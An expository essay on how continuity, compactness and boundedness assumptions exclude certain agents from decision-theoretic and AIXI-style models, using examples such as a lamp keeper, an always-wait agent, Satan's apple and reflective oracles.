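# What Continuity, Compactness and Boundedness Assumptions Exclude from Formal Models of Agents

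## Continuity, compactness and boundedness in models of agents

Researchers in decision theory, economics and the theory of artificial agents prove theorems about idealised agents, for example that an agent with orderly preferences behaves as if it maximised a number, or that a best plan of action exists. Most of these proofs depend on a regularity assumption such as continuity, compactness or boundedness. Authors often introduce these assumptions as technical, and sometimes they are no more than that, but each also rules out some kinds of agent. An agent that must do something eventually, with no deadline, violates continuity in one sense, and an agent with an absolute priority violates it in another. An agent whose values have no upper limit violates boundedness.

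### Histories, policies and utilities

In the usual model, an agent interacts with its environment forever. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, each from a finite set. The resulting infinite sequence of actions and observations is called a history. A policy specifies the agent's next action after every finite sequence of actions and observations, including sequences that may never occur. A utility function u assigns each history a real number, with higher numbers for histories the agent prefers.

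Environments can be random, so a policy usually leaves open which history will occur. What it fixes is a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes (here, over histories). The expected utility of a policy is the average of u under that lottery, with each history weighted by its probability. If a policy leads to a history of utility 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a history of utility 0, its expected utility is 0.3. With infinitely many possible histories the average can be infinite or fail to exist. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, avoid this by considering only bounded utility functions, whose values stay between two fixed real numbers. (Their word for a utility function on histories is "objective".)

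Most work on learning agents uses a narrower model, in which the agent receives a numerical reward at each step and its utility is some sum of the rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward sum in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a universal learning agent, with a utility function on whole histories. They aim to admit as wide a class of utility functions as possible, and they require the functions to be continuous.

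Suppose an agent observes at each step whether a lamp is lit or dark. A lamp keeper gives utility 1 to histories in which the lamp stays lit forever and 0 to all others. A lamp breaker gives utility 1 to histories in which the lamp goes dark at some step, no matter how late, and 0 to histories in which it never does. Both agents are easy to describe and have bounded utility functions, but neither function is continuous.

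### Closeness and horizons

Continuity requires a notion of closeness. For histories, the standard notion depends on how long two of them agree. Each action and the observation that follows it are treated as one symbol. If two histories share their first n symbols and then differ, the distance between them is 2⁻ⁿ. Histories that differ at the first symbol are at distance 1, and histories that first differ at the eleventh are at distance 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Later symbols don't affect the distance, so two histories that first differ at the eleventh symbol are equally far apart whether or not they agree afterward. This distance generates the product topology, and the set of histories with that topology is Cantor space.

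Yang and colleagues define a utility function as continuous if, for every precision ε > 0, there is a finite horizon H such that any two histories agreeing for their first H steps have utilities within ε of each other. Strictly, this defines uniform continuity, since the same H must work for all histories, whereas ordinary continuity allows a different H around each history. On Cantor space the two are equivalent by the Heine–Cantor theorem.

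Discounted reward is the standard example. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent value each step's reward at 0.9 times the reward of the step before. Its utility is

u = (1 − 0.9) × (r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.9² r₃ + …),

where the factor in front scales the total to lie between 0 and 1. Everything after step H can contribute at most 0.1 × (0.9ᴴ + 0.9ᴴ⁺¹ + …), which comes to 0.9ᴴ. Since 0.9⁴³ is about 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ about 0.0097, the first 44 steps settle the utility to within 0.01. A precision of 0.001 takes 66 steps. A more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has to wait 459 steps for a precision of 0.01. The horizon recedes as patience grows, but for any fixed discount factor below 1 it stays finite.

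The lamp keeper has no such horizon. However many steps the lamp has stayed lit, the utility of the history can still turn out to be 0 or 1, so no H works for a precision of, say, one half.

The keeper's and the breaker's utility functions jump in opposite directions, though. Ignoring actions, let hₙ be the history in which the lamp is lit for n steps and dark afterwards. As n grows, these histories approach the one in which the lamp is always lit. For the keeper, their utilities are 0, 0, 0, … and the limit history has utility 1. For the breaker, their utilities are 1, 1, 1, … and the limit history has utility 0. A utility function is upper semicontinuous if the utility of a limit history is never below the limit of the utilities of the histories approaching it. Only the keeper's function has this property. A utility function is lower semicontinuous if the utility of a limit history is never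 above the limit of those utilities, and only the breaker's function has this property. A function with both properties is continuous.

Wyeth and Hutter also allow the exchange to end after finitely many steps, which some AIXI researchers interpret as the agent's death. Their utility functions therefore cover finite histories too, and continuity requires a very long finite history to have nearly the same utility as the infinite histories it resembles. Continuity thus excludes a utility function that assigns 1 to every infinite history and 0 to every finite one, however long.

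### Compactness and the extreme-value theorem

A space is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a point of the space. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 do not form a compact space, because every subsequence of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which is not in the space.

Cantor space is compact because each step offers only finitely many symbols. In any infinite sequence of histories, infinitely many share the same first symbol. Infinitely many of those also share the same second symbol, and so on for every later position. These shared symbols form a history, and a subsequence of the original sequence converges to it. The argument fails if the agent has infinitely many actions. Histories that open with action 1, action 2, action 3 and so on all lie at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence converges. When the set of actions is finite, deterministic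 policies also form a compact space, because a policy is a list of choices from that set, one for each finite history.

By the extreme-value theorem, a continuous real-valued function on a non-empty compact space is bounded and attains a maximum and a minimum. To prove that it attains a maximum, we choose a sequence of points whose values approach the least upper bound. Compactness gives a subsequence that converges to some point of the space, and continuity ensures that the function's value there is no lower than the limit of the values along the subsequence. Upper semicontinuity is enough for this last step, and so for a maximum, and lower semicontinuity is likewise enough for a minimum.

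A continuous utility function u on a compact space of histories is bounded. If u were unbounded, there would be histories hₙ with |u(hₙ)| > n, and by compactness some subsequence would converge to a history h. By continuity, the utilities along that subsequence would converge to the finite number u(h), but their absolute values grow without limit, which is a contradiction.

So every unbounded real-valued utility function on Cantor space is discontinuous. For example, suppose an agent's utility is the number of steps for which the lamp stays lit. The function must assign some real number to the history in which the lamp is always lit. Whatever that number is, there are histories arbitrarily close to this one whose utility is greater by any amount we choose. Assuming continuity in this setting therefore means assuming boundedness too, even if a theorem does not list it as an assumption. Boundedness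 does not imply continuity, as the lamp keeper example shows.

Changing the distance between histories changes which utility functions are continuous. If every two distinct histories are at distance 1, every utility function is continuous, including the breaker's, because no history has near neighbours. But the histories hₙ then have no convergent subsequence, so the space is not compact. More generally, no topology strictly finer than the product topology on Cantor space is compact. Refining the topology to make a discontinuous utility function continuous therefore always destroys compactness, which the extreme-value theorem also requires.

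### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Up to this point the utility function has been a given. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in work of the 1940s, started one stage earlier, from an agent's preferences between lotteries, and asked when those preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Write A ≼ B for "B is at least as good as A", and call A and B equally good if each is at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms:

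- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that a lottery giving A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then for any C and any p, the lottery giving A with probability p and otherwise C is no better than the lottery giving B with probability p and otherwise C.

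For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

The continuity axiom makes it possible to assign numerical utilities to outcomes. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. An outcome in between has utility p if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Bangkok is exactly as good as a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, its utility is 0.75. But if any chance of the worst outcome, however small, makes a gamble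 worse than the middle outcome, no probability produces indifference, and the construction cannot assign the middle outcome a utility. Such an agent gives lexical priority to avoiding the worst outcome, meaning that no gain on anything else compensates for a chance of it.

Many people feel that they would accept no gamble between losing their life and gaining $10, however small the chance of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small chance of death. That is a good point about how people behave, but it leaves open whether someone who did refuse to cross would be making a mistake. The axioms have also been used to test language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) put questions based on all four axioms to several models and found that those which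 reason before answering comply with the axioms more often.

The word "continuity" now stands for two quite different conditions that are easy to confuse. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, complain that the adjective "continuous" hides many meanings, and they sort the ones economists apply to preferences. Some of these conditions use a topology on the options themselves. The von Neumann–Morgenstern condition uses only the closeness of probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1. It concerns changes in a lottery's probabilities while the prizes stay fixed, whereas continuity of a utility function on histories concerns changes in the prizes themselves, from one history to a nearby one.

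The continuity axiom and topological continuity of the utility function do not imply each other. The lamp keeper's expected utility is the probability that the lamp stays lit forever. An agent that maximises this probability satisfies all four axioms, including the continuity axiom, although its utility function on histories is discontinuous. Conversely, every function on a finite set of isolated points is continuous, so topological continuity excludes no agent when there are only three outcomes. But an agent with a lexical priority among those three outcomes violates the continuity axiom.

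A stronger condition on preferences does connect the two. It requires that if a weak preference holds at every point along a converging sequence of lotteries, it also holds in the limit, even when the prizes vary along with their probabilities. Together with the other axioms, this condition yields a utility function that is both continuous and bounded. It excludes the lamp keeper, who, for every n, considers darkness after n steps no better than immediate darkness, but ranks the limit of those histories best.

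### What regularity assumptions are for

Some of the axioms in these theorems were included to make the numerical representation possible, not as requirements of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one such axiom "structural": the assumption in Leonard Savage's theory of the 1950s that the agent is not indifferent between everything. Savage's theory derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Another of its structural axioms is more restrictive. If the agent prefers one act to another, it must be possible to divide the states of the world into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome in that event to anything at all leaves the preference unchanged. An agent that wants to avoid some outcome no matter what it must give up may well violate this axiom.

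A structural axiom can therefore have consequences for behaviour, and sometimes surprising ones. Uyanik and Khan credit the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg with being the first to emphasise this, in a paper of 1941. Suppose the options form a connected set, one that does not fall apart into two separate pieces, and suppose the agent's preferences are continuous and rank every two distinct options strictly. Eilenberg proved that the preferences must then be transitive. Nobody assumed transitivity; it came in with the topology. (Cantor space itself is not connected, since the histories with a given first symbol are cleanly separated from the rest, so the result has no direct grip on preferences over histories. Lotteries over histories do form a connected set.)

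The sense in which a theorem excludes an agent depends on the assumption's role in the proof. An assumption can have at least five such roles.

Of the uses of these assumptions, representing preferences by numbers is the closest to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness and transitivity are enough to assign numbers that preserve the order of finitely many options, but infinitely many options can require more. A proof in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is typical. It works backwards from the last period to show that the prospects open to the agent at each period form a compact space. It follows that the topology has a countable base, and on any such space a continuous, complete and transitive ranking has a continuous utility function. Compactness is more than this step requires, since the real line also has a countable base and is not compact.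 An agent that falls outside a representation theorem still has preferences and may act on them without difficulty, but it is not described as maximising a single real number.

A second use of these assumptions is to guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from the compactness of Cantor space and the continuity of u, though by the remark about maxima above, upper semicontinuity would be enough in place of continuity. The excluded agent can still use its utility function to compare any two policies, but it may have no best policy. The lamp keeper always has one, even though its utility function is discontinuous, while variants of the lamp breaker have none in some environments.

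Regularity assumptions also help guarantee that an accurate forecast exists when an agent reacts to forecasts of its own behaviour. Such a forecast has to be a fixed point, meaning that the agent responds to it by doing what it predicts. Theorems that guarantee fixed points typically assume that the agent's reaction is continuous and that the set of possible forecasts is compact and convex. These assumptions exclude combinations of agent and forecaster in which the agent may act well but no forecast stays true once the agent has heard it.

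A utility function is computable if a program can evaluate it to any desired precision after reading finitely many symbols of the history. Every computable utility function is continuous, because once the program has given an answer accurate to ε, all histories that begin with the symbols it has read get the same answer, so their utilities lie within 2ε of each other. The converse fails, since a utility function that gives every history the same uncomputable number is continuous but not computable. An agent that a theorem excludes for having an uncomputable utility function may still have a clear goal and a trivial best policy. If the lamp keeper controls the switch, its best policy is to leave the lamp on forever, which any program can do, though no program can evaluate the keeper's utility function.

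The lamp breaker's utility satisfies a weaker condition. A program can approximate it from below by reporting 0 until the lamp goes dark and 1 from then on. Wyeth and Hutter call such functions lower semicomputable and note that in general this property guarantees only lower semicontinuity. That does not ensure that a best policy exists, for which the relevant half of continuity is upper semicontinuity.

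Finally, learnability concerns an agent that does not know its environment and has to sample it. Yang and colleagues call an objective PAC-learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, from a number of samples that depends only on the required accuracy, the tolerated chance of failure and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that every continuous objective is PAC-learnable by cutting each history off at the horizon H, filling in the rest arbitrarily, and solving the resulting finite problem with an existing algorithm. A discontinuous objective may have no horizon at which to cut, so this proof does not apply, but the objective can still be learnable. The same paper constructs one that is trivially learnable, which penalises one infinitely intricate history. No finite environment of the kind they consider has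 any chance of producing that history, so all policies score the same.

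## A goal that is always better achieved a little later

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a definition of an agent that could learn to do well in any computable environment. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments count for more. As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that gave them higher probability. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under this weighted mixture. No computer can run it, partly because no program can compute K, so researchers use it as a theoretical ideal. If no policy has the highest expected utility, the definition doesn't pick out an agent.

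Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a general utility function under which an agent always does better by acting a little later, which cannot happen with discounted rewards. At every step the agent either waits or acts. If it first acts at step t, its utility is 1 − 1/t, whatever it does afterwards. If it never acts, its utility is 0. Acting at step 1 therefore gives a utility of 0, acting at step 2 gives 0.5, and acting at step 1,000 gives 0.999. Whenever the agent acts, it would have done better to wait one more step, but waiting forever gives it the lowest possible utility. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected utility is still below 1, and moving every possible action one step later would raise it.

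The agent is otherwise orderly. Its utilities lie between 0 and 1, it can compare any two policies, and its preferences over lotteries satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Waiting is always better only if the agent is sure that the offer will stay open. If each further step carried a 1 per cent chance of the offer lapsing, steps 10 and 11 would tie as the best times to act. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 per step has the same effect.

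### Where the existence proof uses continuity

Wyeth and Hutter model their existence proof on an earlier argument by Lattimore and Hutter. It essentially applies the extreme-value theorem to the expected utility of policies.

Let V* be the least upper bound of the expected utilities of all policies, and let π₁, π₂, π₃, … be policies whose expected utilities approach V*. The sets of actions and observations are finite, so deterministic policies form a compact space and a subsequence converges to some policy π. This means that for every n, all policies far enough along the subsequence agree with π for the first n steps, whatever the environment does.

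Continuity of the utility function now carries over to expected utility. For any precision ε there is a horizon H such that nothing after step H changes the utility of a history by more than ε. Once a policy in the subsequence agrees with π for H steps, the two policies give every history of length H the same probability, so their expected utilities differ by at most ε. The expected utilities along the subsequence therefore approach that of π. They also approach V*, so π has expected utility V* and no policy beats it. (A randomised policy can't do better either, since its expected utility is an average over deterministic ones.)

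In the example, let πₜ be the policy that first acts at step t. These policies converge, as compactness requires, and their limit is the policy that never acts. But their expected utilities approach 1, while the limit policy's expected utility is 0. The second half of the proof fails because there is no horizon. After any number of steps without an action, the utility of the history can still be 0 or as close to 1 as we like.

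Upper semicontinuity is enough for expected utility too. For each n, let uₙ(h) be the least upper bound of the utilities of all histories that share their first n symbols with h. This is an optimistic estimate that assumes the best possible outcome after step n. It never rises as n grows, and it converges to u(h) if u is upper semicontinuous. Because uₙ depends only on the first n symbols, policies far enough along the subsequence have the same expected uₙ as π. Their expected utilities are no higher than this and approach V*, so the expected uₙ of π is at least V* for every n. As n grows, the expected uₙ of π converges to the expected utility of π, which must therefore also be at least V*. The utility function in Wyeth and Hutter's example is not upper semicontinuous, because the optimistic estimate for the history without any action is 1 for every n, while the utility of that history is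 0.

Whether a best policy exists therefore depends on the value of never acting. If we change that value from 0 to c, there is still no best policy for any c below 1, even 0.999. At c = 1 the utility function is continuous, and the best policy is to wait forever. At c = 2 the function jumps upwards in the limit, which upper semicontinuity permits, and waiting forever is again best. Upper semicontinuity excludes an agent who always does better by waiting a little longer, but for whom waiting forever is worse than acting late enough.

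The assumption also excludes some agents that have a best policy. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it ever acts and 0 if it never does. Like the lamp breaker's utility function, this one is not upper semicontinuous, since it drops to 0 at the history without any action. Yet acting at once is a best policy in every environment, because the utility depends only on what the agent itself does.

The lamp breaker's utility depends on the lamp as well. Suppose the breaker gets a single blow, and a blow at step t breaks the lamp with probability 1 − 1/t. Its utility is always 0 or 1, but the expected utility of striking at step t is again 1 − 1/t, so it has no best policy. Upper semicontinuity thus guarantees a best policy in every environment, while an agent that violates it may have one in some environments and not in others. This is a good reason to want upper semicontinuity for a universal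 agent such as AIXI, but not a reason to require full continuity.

### Planning for the worst case

Some agents work with a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst of them. The proof above also covers these agents, because the infimum of any collection of upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous. If the utility function is upper semicontinuous, some policy maximizes worst-case expected utility, whatever set of environments the agent considers.

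*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses compactness for other purposes. In each of T rounds, an agent takes an action, sees an observation and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns each action a closed, convex set of probability distributions over observations, and nature may choose any distribution from that set, including a different one each round. An action's value is its lowest expected reward over its set. The agent's regret is T times the highest such value, minus its total expected reward. When there are finitely many possible observations, closed sets of distributions are compact, so each action's set contains a worst distribution.

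Compactness matters more for applying Sion's minimax theorem, which justifies reversing the order in which the agent and nature choose. Bounding regret directly would require finding a single randomised action that does well against every hypothesis. After the reversal, the agent only has to respond to a known probability distribution over hypotheses. It can do this easily by drawing a hypothesis from it at random and taking the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.

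A simple game shows why the reversal needs compactness. The agent and nature each name a whole number, and the agent wins if its number is at least as large. If the agent has to announce its probabilities first, nature can name a number so large that the agent almost never wins, whereas the agent almost always wins if nature has to announce first. As in the waiting problem, every number has a better one above it.

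For episodes of several steps, one of Appel and Kosoy's theorems requires the agent's prediction of how an episode will go to vary continuously with the policy it adopts. This condition rules out no goals, because it applies to the agent's estimates, and Appel and Kosoy prove that their own estimator always satisfies it. Their framework instead excludes Wyeth and Hutter's example by fixing the number of steps in an episode at H, so the agent should act at the last step.

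### Missing options and ruinous sequences

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a cleaner version, in which God lets you live for any finite time you choose. If a longer life is always better, no choice is best.

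The lifespan problem has no best choice because the finite lifespans have no longest member. If God also offered eternal life, and its utility were the limit of the others, it would be the best choice. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the limiting option of never opening the wine is available, but it is terrible. The distinction between the two cases depends partly on which options we count, since there is no best time to open the wine whether or not we count never opening it. If we count it, the set of options is compact but the utility function is discontinuous. If we leave it out, the utility function is continuous on the remaining options, but the set is no longer compact.

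Arntzenius and colleagues focus more on a different failure, in which a series of sensible choices leads to disaster. In one puzzle, a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening, as he leaves Hell, God offers him the same deal again, and he always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. They reply that the value of today's deal depends on which later offers he would accept, and that he never considered this.

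Satan's apple is a harder case because Eve doesn't make that mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because it gives her more apple and one extra piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and is expelled.

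Suppose piece n is a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the apple, and staying in the Garden is worth as much as two whole apples. Taking nothing gives Eve a utility of 2, and taking the first ten pieces gives her just under 3. Her utility approaches 3 as the number of pieces grows, but drops to 1 if she takes them all. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this pattern "discontinuity at infinity": a sequence of choices, each apparently reasonable, converges to a limit whose utility is much lower than the utilities along the way suggest. Eve's utility is not upper semicontinuous, and, as in the waiting problem, there is no best plan.

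Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require an agent to choose its dominant options. They use a finite analogy to explain why Satan's argument is appealing. If your green trousers go better than any others with every possible outfit, then the best outfit must include them, since otherwise you could improve it by changing trousers. This proof requires only that a best outfit exists, which is guaranteed if there are finitely many outfits but can also be true if there are infinitely many. If Eve's utility function were upper semicontinuous, a best set of pieces would exist, and by the same reasoning it would have to contain every piece. Satan's argument would then be valid even with infinitely many pieces, but it fails because Eve's utility drops at the limit.

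An agent can also go wrong when a best policy does exist. In a note, Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say 0 or 1 on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says 1 infinitely often. Always saying 1 is a best policy. But no single answer makes any difference, so if Fred holds his later answers fixed he is indifferent every time, and he may end up saying 0 forever. (Wyeth and Hutter warn that goals about tail events, which no finite stretch of a history can settle, commonly have no optimal policy. Fred's prize is a tail event that has one.)

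### Settling for less than the best

A theorist can exclude all such agents by assuming continuity, though there are less drastic responses. Arntzenius and colleagues regard restrictions of this kind on the scope of decision theory as a last resort, because they look ad hoc and leave the puzzles unexplained.

The obvious solution is to accept a nearly optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter's agent gets 0.99 by acting at step 100, and for any ε > 0 it can get within ε of 1 by acting late enough. Nearly optimal policies exist even without continuity or compactness. As long as utility has an upper limit, expected utilities have a least upper bound, and by definition some policy comes within ε of it. Much existing theory requires only near-optimality. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^α for some α < 1, which means that the average regret per round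 shrinks to zero. Work on computing AIXI also aims at approximations within ε.

Near-optimality does leave open what the agent will do. A smaller ε is always better, so choosing ε raises the original problem again. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this. For someone choosing a lifespan, with utility that rises towards a limit, they offer the "useful vague guideline" of picking a large number. Where there is no limit, they say, even this guideline is unavailable unless one stipulates a threshold. Without a threshold, only a ranking remains, on which asking for two years is better than asking for one. That seems right to me as an account of the choice, but it can't define an agent, because a definition has to specify a policy.

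An agent can also get 0 by continually revising its plans. Suppose that at every step it makes a new plan to act 100 steps later. Each plan is within 0.01 of the best obtainable, but the agent never acts. It can avoid this by acting as soon as acting now comes within 0.01 of the best it could still get, which happens at step 100.

Satisficing, or accepting any outcome above a threshold, works in much the same way. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 in effect maximises a new utility function, worth 1 if it first acts at step 100 or later and 0 otherwise. This function isn't upper semicontinuous either, but it does have best policies, since first acting at any step from 100 on achieves the maximum. The drawback is that from step 100 on, acting now and acting later are equally good, which can lead to the procrastination paradox, where an agent keeps leaving a task to its later self.

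If Eve can irrevocably bind herself to take the first million pieces and no others, she can't revise her plan later, and she stays in the Garden with nearly all of the apple. She still has no best plan to bind herself to, since taking one more piece would always be better. The binding also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve has even a one-in-ten-million independent chance of slipping and taking each later piece, she will almost surely take infinitely many and lose the Garden.

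The same slips would keep Wyeth and Hutter's agent from waiting forever. If it intends to wait forever but acts by accident with probability p at each step, its expected utility is 1 − p ln(1/p)/(1 − p). When p is one in ten million, that is about 0.999998. An agent could get the same result on purpose by tossing a coin at each step that lands heads with probability p, provided that it does act when the coin lands heads.

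Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she can't bind herself and is sure that taking one piece has no influence on what she does about the others. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and considering only Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. On their view, Eve is perfectly rational and suffers only because she can't bind herself.

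Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind this defence, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. A possible example is the debate over cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for one swap after another and end up where they started, which is a standard argument against such preferences. But they could also avoid this by binding themselves to stop trading, so it is hard to use the principle to excuse Eve without seeming to excuse them too.

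If Wyeth and Hutter's agent can't bind itself, it is in a stranger position than Eve. Eve has a pattern of choices that is consistent with her knowing what she will do, even though she loses the Garden by following it, but the waiting agent has no such pattern. Suppose it predicts its later choices correctly and at each step does what is best given those choices. It should wait if it would act at some later step. Otherwise it should act, at any step after the first. If it would act at some step t, then it would not act at any step after t. But at step t + 1 it would expect no later action, so it should act there. If it would never act, it should act at step 2. Either way its predictions are wrong, and letting it randomise doesn't help.

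## Agents that react to predictions of their own behaviour

A contrarian agent can falsify every prediction of its behaviour with a single chance to act, whereas the waiting agent needs infinitely many. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q that the agent will act, and the agent acts if q is below one half and otherwise does nothing. If the forecaster announces 0.3, the agent is certain to act, so the accurate forecast would have been 1. If the forecaster announces 0.5 or 0.9, the agent is certain not to act, and the accurate forecast would have been 0. No value of q equals the probability that the agent acts once q is announced.

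Randomising does help in this case. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act when it hears exactly 0.5, and otherwise behaves as before, then 0.5 is an accurate forecast. But the probability of acting at the threshold must equal the threshold itself. If the agent acted with probability 0.6 on hearing 0.5, there would again be no accurate forecast, and a contrarian with its threshold at 0.8 would need to act with probability 0.8 on hearing 0.8.

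Alternatively, the agent can replace the jump with a steep ramp. It could always act on forecasts up to 0.49, never act on forecasts of 0.51 or more, and act with probability 25.5 − 50q on a forecast q in between. A forecast is accurate if q = 25.5 − 50q, which gives q = 0.5. With the threshold at 0.8 and a ramp of the same width, the accurate forecast is about 0.794, and it approaches 0.8 as the ramp gets narrower.

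### The fixed-point theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

An accurate forecast is a fixed point of the function that takes each forecast to the agent's response. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. (A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) When forecasts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1, the response minus the forecast is at least 0 when the forecast is 0 and at most 0 when the forecast is 1. If the function is continuous, this difference must therefore equal 0 at some forecast from 0 to 1.

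The contrarian shows why the function has to be continuous. Compactness matters because the function (q + 1)/2 moves every number in [0, 1) to the right, and its only fixed point is 1, the missing endpoint. Convexity matters because a quarter turn of a circle moves every point on it.

Kakutani's theorem covers agents with more than one permitted response to a forecast. It again requires a non-empty, compact, convex set, and each forecast q in the set must have a non-empty, convex set f(q) of permitted responses. The graph of f must also be closed, which means that if forecasts converge to q, and permitted responses to them converge to r, then r is a permitted response to q. Under these conditions, some forecast q is a permitted response to itself.

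The contrarian responds to forecasts just below one half with 1 and to those just above with 0, so a closed graph requires permitting both responses at one half. Neither response equals the forecast, so there is still no fixed point. Convexity requires permitting every probability in between as well, including one half, which is a fixed point. A common proof of Kakutani's theorem approximates f by increasingly steep continuous functions, applies Brouwer's theorem to each, and uses compactness to find a limit of their fixed points. Randomising at the threshold is therefore the limit of continuous responses that fall from 1 to 0 over an ever narrower range of forecasts.

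The theorem doesn't apply to the waiting agent, because the graph of its best responses isn't closed. Waiting is best if the agent expects to act eventually, however late, but not if it expects never to act.

### A language that describes its own probabilities

The contrarian corresponds to the liar sentence in logic, which is true exactly when it is false. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* starts from Tarski's 1936 theorem that adding a truth predicate to a sufficiently expressive language makes it inconsistent. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

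"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" proposes a reflection principle for a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol for P itself. The principle requires P to be approximately correct about its own values. If P(φ) lies strictly between rational numbers a and b, then P must assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

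Suppose a sentence G is true exactly when P(G) is below 0.5. If P(G) were below 0.5, then by the reflection principle P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact too, and P(G) would be 0. So P(G) is exactly 0.5. If P also had to assign probability 1 to P(G) being exactly 0.5, it would have to assign probability 0 to G, which is a contradiction. The strict inequalities in the reflection principle prevent this. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.5, but it assigns only probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

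The proof that such a P exists uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The permitted responses to a candidate P are all the coherent probability assignments that give probability 1 to every strict inequality true of P. Any mixture of two such assignments is another, so the set is convex. The graph of the map from candidates to permitted responses is closed because a strict inequality that holds for the limit of a sequence of assignments also holds for all those far enough along the sequence. An exact equality can hold at the limit without holding for any assignment in the sequence, so the proof would fail if P had to assign probability 1 to statements of its exact values. The theorem gives no way to compute P.

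### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Programs that try to predict each other run into the same difficulty. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs with access to each other's source code, and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. Even if both could predict correctly, the loser would do better by switching, so no pair of choices is consistent.

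Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give such programs access to an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions they couldn't settle by computation. A query consists of a machine M, which may use the same oracle, and a rational number p. For machines that are sure to halt with output 0 or 1, the definition of a reflective oracle O is:

- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1;
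- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0;
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias.

A self-contradicting machine can query the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and output the opposite of the answer. If the machine output 1 with probability above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1 and the machine would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.5, the machine would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, which requires the oracle to answer 1 with probability 0.5. If the machine instead queries with p = 0.8, it must output 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.2.

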